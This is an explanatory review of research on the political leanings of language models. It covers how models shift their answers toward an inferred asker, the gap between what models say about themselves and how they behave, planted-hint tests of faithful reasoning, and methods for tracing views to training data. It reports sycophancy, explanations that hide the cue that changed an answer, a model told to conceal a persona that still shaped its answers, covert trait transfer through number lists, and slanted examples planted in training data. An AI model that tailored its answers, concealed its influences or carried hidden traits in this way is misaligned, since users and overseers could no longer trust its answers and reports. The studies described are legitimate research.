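Most tests place language models left of centre. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, checked whether that result depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of questions:

- the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz
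- 25 questions from a quiz by the Pew Research Center that sorts Americans into political types
- 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered

When the prompt contained no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three sets. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 survey questions that most divided the two parties and put one sentence in front of each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

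| Who is asking | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was Republican, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, so every model ended up closer to Republicans on most of these questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from left to right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

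The shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left, measured by how far the models' answers moved relative to those of each party's supporters. Measured in shares of questions, the contrast is smaller, with shifts of 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 points to the left. A model that already sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can also move only 25 points further left.

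Törnberg and Schimmel interpret the shift as sycophancy, but "As a conservative Republican" could also work as an instruction to answer like one. They argue that instructions can't be the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). This argument is weak because if every model switched to playing a conservative, they would all end up in similar positions, and those that started furthest left would move furthest.

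Törnberg and Schimmel also tested what the models assumed about the asker. On the 30 most divisive questions, each model had to say which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving its own. With no asker described, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. They named the Democrats' answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking the questions, 94% of 353 replies described a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore suspect that models usually test as left-leaning partly because they are trying to please an imagined academic.

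They treat these replies as evidence of how a model interprets a prompt, not of what produced its answer, because models' reports about themselves can be wrong. A simpler explanation may be that a model that favours an answer assumes the asker wants it too. When the prompt came from "an ordinary American" or a retiree filling in a survey, the answers moved right by only 0.03 to 0.04 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions.

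The default leaning therefore seems real, but it does little to predict the answers a particular user will get. If a model told a self-described conservative "I lean left," that would probably be an inaccurate description of its next answer.

### When the chatbot remembers the user

Few people state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot may infer it from earlier conversations. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested this in the real accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension put each political question to a user's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing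 which answers were personalised.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers. Its sources and tone were much the same with and without memory, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

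These results are preliminary, and the effect is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found when they stated the asker's party. Switching memory off also doesn't make the user anonymous, since models often still have access to the person's name and rough location. But a shift in emphasis is hard to notice, because each user normally sees only one version of the answer.

### The leaning changes with the test

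*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) measured models' politics in two ways. 66 models answered a questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss online voting aid, which 184 elected members of parliament had also completed. Leading models also read official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and voted yes or no, and eight of these models answered often enough to analyse.

On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed most with the parties of the left and least with those of the right, but in the referendums they agreed most with the centre. They matched the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more often than the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but matched Die Mitte 22 points more often than the Social Democrats in the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its direction in the referendums, although with only eight models, the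 comparison could have detected only a strong relationship.

Some of the models' voting patterns don't fit a left-right scale. Grok voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums, opposing progressive and conservative proposals about equally often. Mistral's model voted the same way in all four of Switzerland's national languages only half the time. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, which could mean that it is close to the Swiss majority or that it had learned the results in training.

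The two tests also differed in format, because the questionnaire allowed "rather yes" and "rather no". *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that forced-choice formats may create the measured left lean, because they don't let a model answer that both sides have a point. The model it tested gave balanced answers to all 84 open-ended prompts.

A Washington Post test of six leading models led to a similar dispute. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that most of the models leaned left, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, objects that the test limited answers to 30 words, and reports that ChatGPT usually gives both sides under realistic conditions.

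Models don't always turn neutral when they can write freely, though. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a friend asking for support after their city promises to protect undocumented migrants. AI judges scored the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the same judges gave a deliberately balanced reply 15.5, so a model that averaged 25 was only about 10 points to the left of that reply.

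The models gave firmer answers as the scenarios added deadlines and conflicting loyalties, but no model's overall leaning moved by more than 8.5 points on the 200-point scale.

How partisan a model appears also depends on the comparison group. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. The models looked moderate beside members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, but all of them fell on the Democratic side when compared with ordinary voters, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. An average can also hide opposite positions on different issues. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

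Models' political leanings show some stability. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) placed nearly all of 26 models in the libertarian-left region, and differences between models accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores. Rewording the questions accounted for under 2%, according to Barmettler's summary. A statement about a model's leaning can therefore be accurate if it gives the conditions, as in "On US survey questions, with no information about the user, this model's answers are usually closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'." A developer can measure the leaning and write the statement into the product, so the model doesn't need insight into itself to make it.

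### What models say when asked about themselves

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT replies that it holds no political views when asked directly. Many studies, however, have measured a left lean in its answers. A program may have no beliefs and still give answers that favour one side, but a reader could easily take "I have no political views" to mean "my answers have no slant", which is often false.

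No published study seems to compare models' descriptions of their own politics with their measured politics. The closest evidence concerns personality. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models.

Models' descriptions of their own personalities often do not match their behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-descriptions with how they acted in matching scenarios. The models with the highest self-reported level of a trait were often not the ones that showed it most. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that self-reports predicted behaviour little better than chance in small and mid-sized models, and only sporadically in leading models.

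*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that self-reports can be very consistent and still wrong. Its questionnaire passed the standard checks of internal reliability, but the answers barely matched human ratings of the same models' behaviour. On one trait related to helpfulness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people, so a developer relying on AI judges would have concluded that the models described themselves well.

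### Planted hints

A general leaning doesn't explain a particular answer. To find out whether a model can name what influenced one answer, researchers plant the influence themselves:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint added, such as "Hint: A".
3. If the answer changes to A, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

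If a hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in five of those 20 explanations, its disclosure rate is 25%. The other 80 explanations should also be checked for false attributions to the hint, because a model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100% even if it had no information about its own workings.

Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The models' explanations sounded reasonable but left out the planted cue. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and the written reasoning often left out the cue too.

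In a political experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, took the Political Compass Test while playing a Democrat or a Republican and was told never to mention that identity. It never did, but the identity changed its answers at least as much as when the model was allowed to mention it. Because the model was following instructions, this doesn't show that models hide their influences unprompted. But an operator could put the same instructions in a system prompt, and the user would get a slanted answer with a neutral-sounding explanation.

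People also misreport what influenced them. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what usually causes such behaviour, so their explanations are no more accurate than an onlooker's. The same could be true of a model trained on millions of explanations written by people.

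Planted hints are becoming less useful as tests because newer models are swayed by them less often. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Hints may still work for political questions, since a single sentence about the asker shifted answers a long way in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. But the models in that experiment replied with a single letter, so there were no explanations to check for a mention of the asker's party.

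### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Another test, suggested by Nisbett and Wilson's onlooker, is to compare a model's explanations with an outside observer's. If the model has privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own workings that the observer lacks, its explanations should be more informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how informative an explanation is by how well it helps someone predict the model's next answer.

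In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then sees a slightly different patient, such as an older one, and guesses the first model's judgment, once without the explanation and once with it. If the first model relied on age and its explanation mentions age, the predictor should do better with the explanation. The gain is the share of the predictor's unaided errors that the explanation removes, which is the corrected score *g* from the first section with unaided accuracy as the baseline. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8/30, or 27%.

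Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The team then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
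| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger. This supports some privileged access. But the advantage was only about two to four points, and the outside models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. So any capable model that sees the question and the answer can provide most of what makes a self-explanation useful, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

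The gain was smallest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, which are probably the closest of the tasks to political questions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were misleading enough that all five predictors got the next answer wrong.

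In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) apply a stricter standard. They ask for evidence that a model can represent its own internal state, meaning the numbers it computes while processing text, and find that earlier experiments did not provide it.

In one of those experiments, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal state while it read them. The model then learned from examples to predict a sentence's group, which looked like self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues showed that simple software did at least as well using only the input words. When they defined the groups so that the sentences' meaning gave no clue, the models did little better than they would have by always naming the larger group.

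In another experiment, Anthropic altered Claude's internal state directly and found that Claude sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues later tried this with four openly available models and added a condition in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards an idea. The models often reported that someone had tampered with their internal state when no one had. They may have noticed something odd without being able to tell where it came from.

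*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found a clearer negative result in eight fairly small models. The models' reports would have distinguished a run with an altered internal state from one without it 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In two of the models, the information was present but didn't reach their answers, since simple software that read their internal states detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy.

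These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. A model can give a useful explanation without introspection. If it has learned that age matters in heart disease, it will use age in its diagnosis and mention age when asked for its reasons. Similarly, a model asked why it opposes rent control can give the arguments against it, which may help a reader predict what it will say about a rent freeze. But if the model opposed rent control because the user mentioned owning flats, those arguments won't reveal that.

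### Training models to report on themselves

To test whether a model can describe its own priorities, researchers need to know what those priorities are. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by creating them. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features. The character always chooses the option *o* with the higher score

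$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where *wᵢ* is the weight on feature *i* and *oᵢ* is how much of that feature the option has, from 0 to 1. To take an invented case with two features, suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor space and −20 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.5 and 1 scores 10, and one with 0.4 and 0 scores 24, so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the low ceiling.

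The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then inferred each model's actual weights from new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. The weights were random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the actual ones.

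| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of about 0.5 means the reports captured roughly a quarter of the variation in the real weights. Practice raised that share to just over half. Plunkett and colleagues tested the improvement on characters whose weights had not appeared in the practice, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. Practice also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

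Singh and colleagues accept that this experiment rules out guessing from the input. But they point out that a model may have stored a fact about itself, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", without observing its decision as it happens. A stored fact like this would support the disclosure "I usually give this a lot of weight" better than "this is what decided my answer just now".

A model that learns to make the choices it was trained to make may still report inaccurately on how it chooses. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the training with Qwen3 models. Partway through, the largest model chose much as the characters would (a correlation of 0.82), but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. More training on choices alone raised the second correlation to 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose just as well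 but never learned to report accurately, and two of them ended up with reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth.

A reader couldn't tell from the reports which models were accurate. Atkinson and colleagues found that the accurate models relied on more similar parts of the network for choosing and for reporting than the others did. If that holds outside this narrow setting, a developer could use this difference to check whether a model's self-reports are worth showing to users.

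In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question closer to what a reader wants to know: "If the cue were removed, how would the answer change?" In one task, the cue was a hint on a multiple-choice question. In another, the cue was whether the model read a story about a personal conflict as the user's own or someone else's, which can matter because models tend to judge users more kindly.

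Such training also changes a model's behaviour, so the model may learn to describe an earlier version of itself. Guo and colleagues found that when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour correctly in 79% of cases for the hints and 82% for the stories. This worked only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to its original behaviour. Otherwise, its explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

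No one seems to have tried this training on political answers. It would suit them, because researchers can produce the correct explanations automatically by asking each question with and without stating the user's party.

### What "I lean towards this view because…" can mean

The remark about economists has more than one possible meaning. It can be an argument for the model's view on rent control, in which case a reader can check the remark against polls of economists. It can also be a prediction that the model would answer differently if economists thought otherwise. A model's explanations of its own answers help with such predictions, but only modestly, and they help least on moral questions.

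There is little reason to believe a model's explanation of its answer as an account of what happened inside the model. The model may have written the explanation after reaching the answer, just as it can attach a citation afterwards. A claim about its training has even less support, since the model can't look up the texts it was trained on.

An honest model could write, "Most economists hold this view. You mentioned that you own flats, and I can't tell whether that affected my answer." The service that runs the model can do better by testing for that influence. For example, it could ask the same question 20 times without the user's details and report that the answer stayed the same in 18 of them. A single rerun wouldn't be enough, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the user's details stay the same. In the Princeton audit, turning memory on added only 0.12 standard deviations to that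 ordinary variation.

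## Can a viewpoint be traced to the training data?

A model can't look up where it learned something, because its weights don't record which texts shaped them. Every training document changes many weights a little, and later documents change the same weights again. Similarly, a shop's running total depends on every sale, but nobody can recover a single sale from it.

Researchers have three main ways to trace a viewpoint to the training data. They can search the data for text that matches the answer, estimate how much each document influenced the answer, or build models that keep track of sources from the start. All three require access to the training data, which most makers of commercial models keep private.

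### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace searches everything that the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used to train its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe its five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping the longest version of each match.
2. It keeps the most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).
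3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the whole question and answer.

The software judges how unusual a match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. A match of three tokens that each make up one in 10,000 of the training data scores 10⁻¹², while a match of five tokens that each make up one in 100 scores 10⁻¹⁰. The shorter match is rarer, so it ranks first.

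For one OLMo model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens but takes about 4.5 seconds. The institute has sorted every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match in the training data as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The sentence "Rent control reduces the supply of housing" might appear in hundreds of documents, some of which quote it to reject it. The model could have written the sentence even if any one of those documents had been missing, or it could have picked up the view from documents that word it differently.

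Matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names in it. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method, because each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. An argument that a model paraphrases would cause the same problem.

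*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same kind of matching to a model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are short, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Readers most want to trace the decision, but a word such as "oppose" appears in too many documents for a match to identify the decision's source.

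### Estimating influence

Influence functions try to measure cause. They estimate how much more likely the answer would have become if a document had counted for slightly more in training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the formula as

$$\tau(d, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

where *d* is a training document, *q* is a question with its answer, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the model finds a text improbable. The formula has three parts:

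- ∇*L*(*d*), the gradient on the document, has one number for each weight. It gives the change in the document's loss when that weight rises slightly, and so the direction in which the document pushed the weights.
- ∇*L*(*q*), the gradient on the answer, gives the same information for the answer, and so identifies the weights that the answer depends on.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how fast the gradients change as the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the document's push into an actual shift in the weights. A push moves a weight a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply.

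A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely. Suppose an invented model has two weights, with an answer gradient of (2, 1) and a document gradient of (3, −1). Without the Hessian, the score would be 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, which would suggest that the document made the answer more likely. But if the curvature is 6 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, dividing each product by its weight's curvature gives a score of 6/6 − 1/0.5 = −1, which means that the document made the answer less likely.

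The full Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or 16 quintillion entries for a model with four billion weights. Researchers therefore approximate it, for example by treating each layer separately or compressing the gradients. Some methods leave it out entirely.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prototype Language Models* that the usual methods wrongly assume a language model's training settles on a single best set of weights. Training on the same documents in a different order gives a different model, so a document's estimated influence may be due to chance.

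### Checking the estimates

The most direct check is to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and compare the two models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that this takes too much computation for large models, and that even approximate versions take hundreds of training runs. They instead compared methods for estimating a document's influence on practical tasks, such as finding harmful training examples. No method did best on every task, and simpler techniques that don't estimate influence sometimes did as well.

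Retraining has shown that some estimates of which documents influence a model's output are weak. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Coalson and colleagues estimated which documents made a small model write toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest estimated influence cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all the documents cut it by 33% but made the model worse at ordinary prediction. Acting on particular tokens instead of whole documents cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

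Yu and colleagues found that whole-document scores can fail when many documents state the same fact. They taught a model made-up facts, such as that a function called "f2" always returns "v2", so only their own documents could be the source. The TRAK method found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but under 10% when 50 did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout because the made-up names identified the sources.

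Only a few tokens in each document carry the fact, and the methods average over all of them. The usual loss makes this worse. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

When the model gives a token a probability *p* of 0.99, the factor (1 − *p*) shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of its size, so the tokens the model has learned best count least. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%. Either change alone reached 30% to 35%. Removing the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate benchmark that checks estimates by retraining.

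These repairs suit facts because a name or number takes up only a few tokens. But a viewpoint such as hostility to landlords can run through an entire article, so keeping only ten tokens might discard most of the evidence.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one kind of attribution method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer who reports that certain documents shaped a viewpoint should therefore say how it found those documents and whether other methods identify the same ones.

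### An invented encyclopedia

Finding a document that supports an answer differs from finding what caused the answer, but it is also hard. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote an encyclopedia of 3,537 articles about invented people, places and events. They trained nine openly available models on it and asked each one short questions. A tracing method then had to find the article that supported each answer.

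Decoys called anti-documents make tracing harder. A decoy keeps the original article's topic, name and much of its wording, but lacks the facts needed to answer the question or gives different ones. For example, an article on an invented bridge might still give its length and architect but omit the year it opened. A method that looks for similar topics would pick the decoy for a question about the year.

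They also altered the questions by swapping in unrelated words, adding filler, putting them in a role-play or asking them indirectly. Recall@10 is the percentage of answers for which the method's top ten articles include at least one right article. The table shows averages over all models and kinds of question.

| Method | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| The best of 11 ordinary search methods | 37.3 |
| SteerFuse, which also uses the model's internal state | 42.3 |
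| ScoringModel, which learns from known sources and decoys | 52.2 |

On the transformed questions, ScoringModel beat the best search method by 13.2 points on average, and by 26.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It learned in training to distinguish documents that support the answer from those that merely resemble it.

Even so, for almost half of the answers, none of its top ten articles was right. Real training data has billions of documents instead of thousands, and no answer key to learn from. The test also measures only whether an article supports the answer, not whether removing the article would change it.

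### Models that keep track of sources

A developer could avoid some of this tracing work by training the model to cite its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each training document an identifier and taught the model to associate it with the document's contents. They then trained the model to cite the identifier when asked. This worked on artificial data with little loss of general ability, but it depended on adding altered copies of the documents to the training data. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a more realistic test that used Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, with titles as identifiers.

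Such citations have the same weakness as citations to retrieved passages. A model may learn to cite a title that fits a claim it learned elsewhere. A single title is also a poor description of where a view came from if the model absorbed that view from thousands of articles.

Ley and colleagues changed the model's design instead. Just before an ordinary model picks the next token, it turns its internal state into a score for every possible token. Their model, PRISM, first compares that state with a set of learned patterns called prototypes, and keeps the few that match best. Training pulls each prototype towards a group of similar passages in the data. The scores for the next token are then

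$$\ell = W r + \sum_{i} a_i\, W p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is a prototype, *aᵢ* is how closely it matches, *W* converts internal states into token scores, and *r* is whatever the prototypes leave unexplained.

Because the contributions are added together, anyone with access to the model can see how much each prototype contributed. When one version had to complete a children's story in which Timmy learned that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little", it gave high probabilities to words including "help", "glue", "love" and "patience". A researcher can check which prototypes contributed more to "glue" than to "patience" and read the training passages closest to them. Suppressing a prototype shows whether it affected the output, and can remove an unwanted behaviour without retraining.

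The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The models scored no more than 2.5 points below ordinary ones of the same size, and estimating influence was about 500 times faster. But the prototypes explain only the last step. The earlier layers are those of an ordinary network, so how a passage shaped them remains unknown. Prototypes also point to groups of similar passages rather than single documents, which may work better for tracing viewpoints than facts.

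### From a fact to a viewpoint

Opposition to rent control has no single source in the training data, unlike the year of a rent-control law, which appears in particular documents. Removing one article against rent control from billions of documents would change nothing, but removing all such articles might change a lot. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing the whole mixture of data are separate experiments, so an estimate of one effect can't stand in for the others. Adding up the scores of individual documents doesn't give their effect as a group either.

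A model's statement that it opposes rent control "because most economics writing does" is a claim about its training data as a whole. Testing that claim by training another model on a different mix of data is expensive. Comparing the overall leaning of the training data with that of the model is cheaper.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from each training dataset of three open model families. They had language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

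| Dataset | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In every dataset, more than 93% of the documents took no clear side. The last two rows show post-training data, which contained less political text but skewed further left. In a check on news articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher.

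Ceron and colleagues then measured the stance of each dataset on eight policy issues as

$$S_{\text{policy}} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where *S* and *O* are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy. With 60 in support and 20 against, the result is 0.5. They compared these figures with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting aids, and found an average correlation of 0.88.

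Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlations don't prove causation. The stances of the four pretraining datasets also correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own training data.

OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training. The post-training data also leaned that way and could have strengthened the leaning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages.

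### Models, data and survey respondents

A model's views might match its training data only because both match public opinion. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S, et al., 2025) tested this with 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. A survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with each ruling. Eight models answered the same questions 30 times each. The researchers also searched five training datasets for documents about each case and had Llama 3 rate how far each document supported the ruling.

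The viewpoints in two OLMo models' answers correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with those in Dolma, their training dataset. They matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the survey respondents' views, so public opinion doesn't explain the resemblance.

The other results were less clear. GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other datasets better than it matched people, although OpenAI hasn't revealed what it trained GPT-4o on. A match with a dataset therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from it. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a public stand-in for its training data and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance.

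The two studies also disagree about post-training. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' opinions and their post-training data, while Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. The studies used different generations of OLMo and different questions, so both results could be correct.

### What the developer adds

Developers choose which texts to include in the training data and how to train the model further, and models from different developers differ in the viewpoints they express. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was.

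American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The figures the Chinese models favoured more were mostly Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty.

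Language alone can't explain the gap between Gemini and Grok. But the title of Buyl and colleagues' paper claims more than the evidence supports, because they compared models by company and country without measuring what the people who built them believe. They also didn't try to identify what caused the differences between models, since most companies publish too little about how they design them.

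To prove that training data caused a model's leaning, researchers have to change the data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with pretraining experiments in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which reports six studies. Before the experiments, they looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in open training datasets, and afterwards they audited commercial models. Chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and similar patterns appeared across 37 countries, according to UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, so Waight and colleagues studied China in more detail.

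When a language has little text online, one government's output can make up a large share of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A model's answers in Uyghur may therefore have different origins from its answers in English, even when the answers agree.

A training document's influence also depends on how it is written. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that training documents which passed moral judgement on the treatment of animals shifted a model's reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes did. Counting documents by topic would miss that difference.

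Developers can also shape a viewpoint by leaving text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a developer filtering Russian state propaganda out of its training data, partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views. Searching the remaining documents would not reveal what the developer removed. A reader would need the filtering rules as well as the data to explain the views in such a model's answers about the war in Ukraine.

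To test whether influence estimates work on opinions, researchers can add a known opinion to the training data. *f-INE* (2025) adds 50 examples slanted against Joe Biden to a clean training set. In one, the answer lists Biden's diplomatic initiatives but adds that critics think they may be "more about optics than effective change". A good method should trace the model's negative answers about Biden back to these examples, where the opinion is at least visible in the text.

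### Traits that leave no visible trace

Some traits pass through data that contains no sign of them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
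2. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on the lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it may now name cats far more often.

A keyword search or a careful reader would find nothing about cats in those lists. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the trait passes to the student through a few positions where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stops the transfer.

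The effect normally requires the student and teacher to start from the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model named cats 2.0% of the time before training on an OLMo teacher's lists and 1.2% of the time after.

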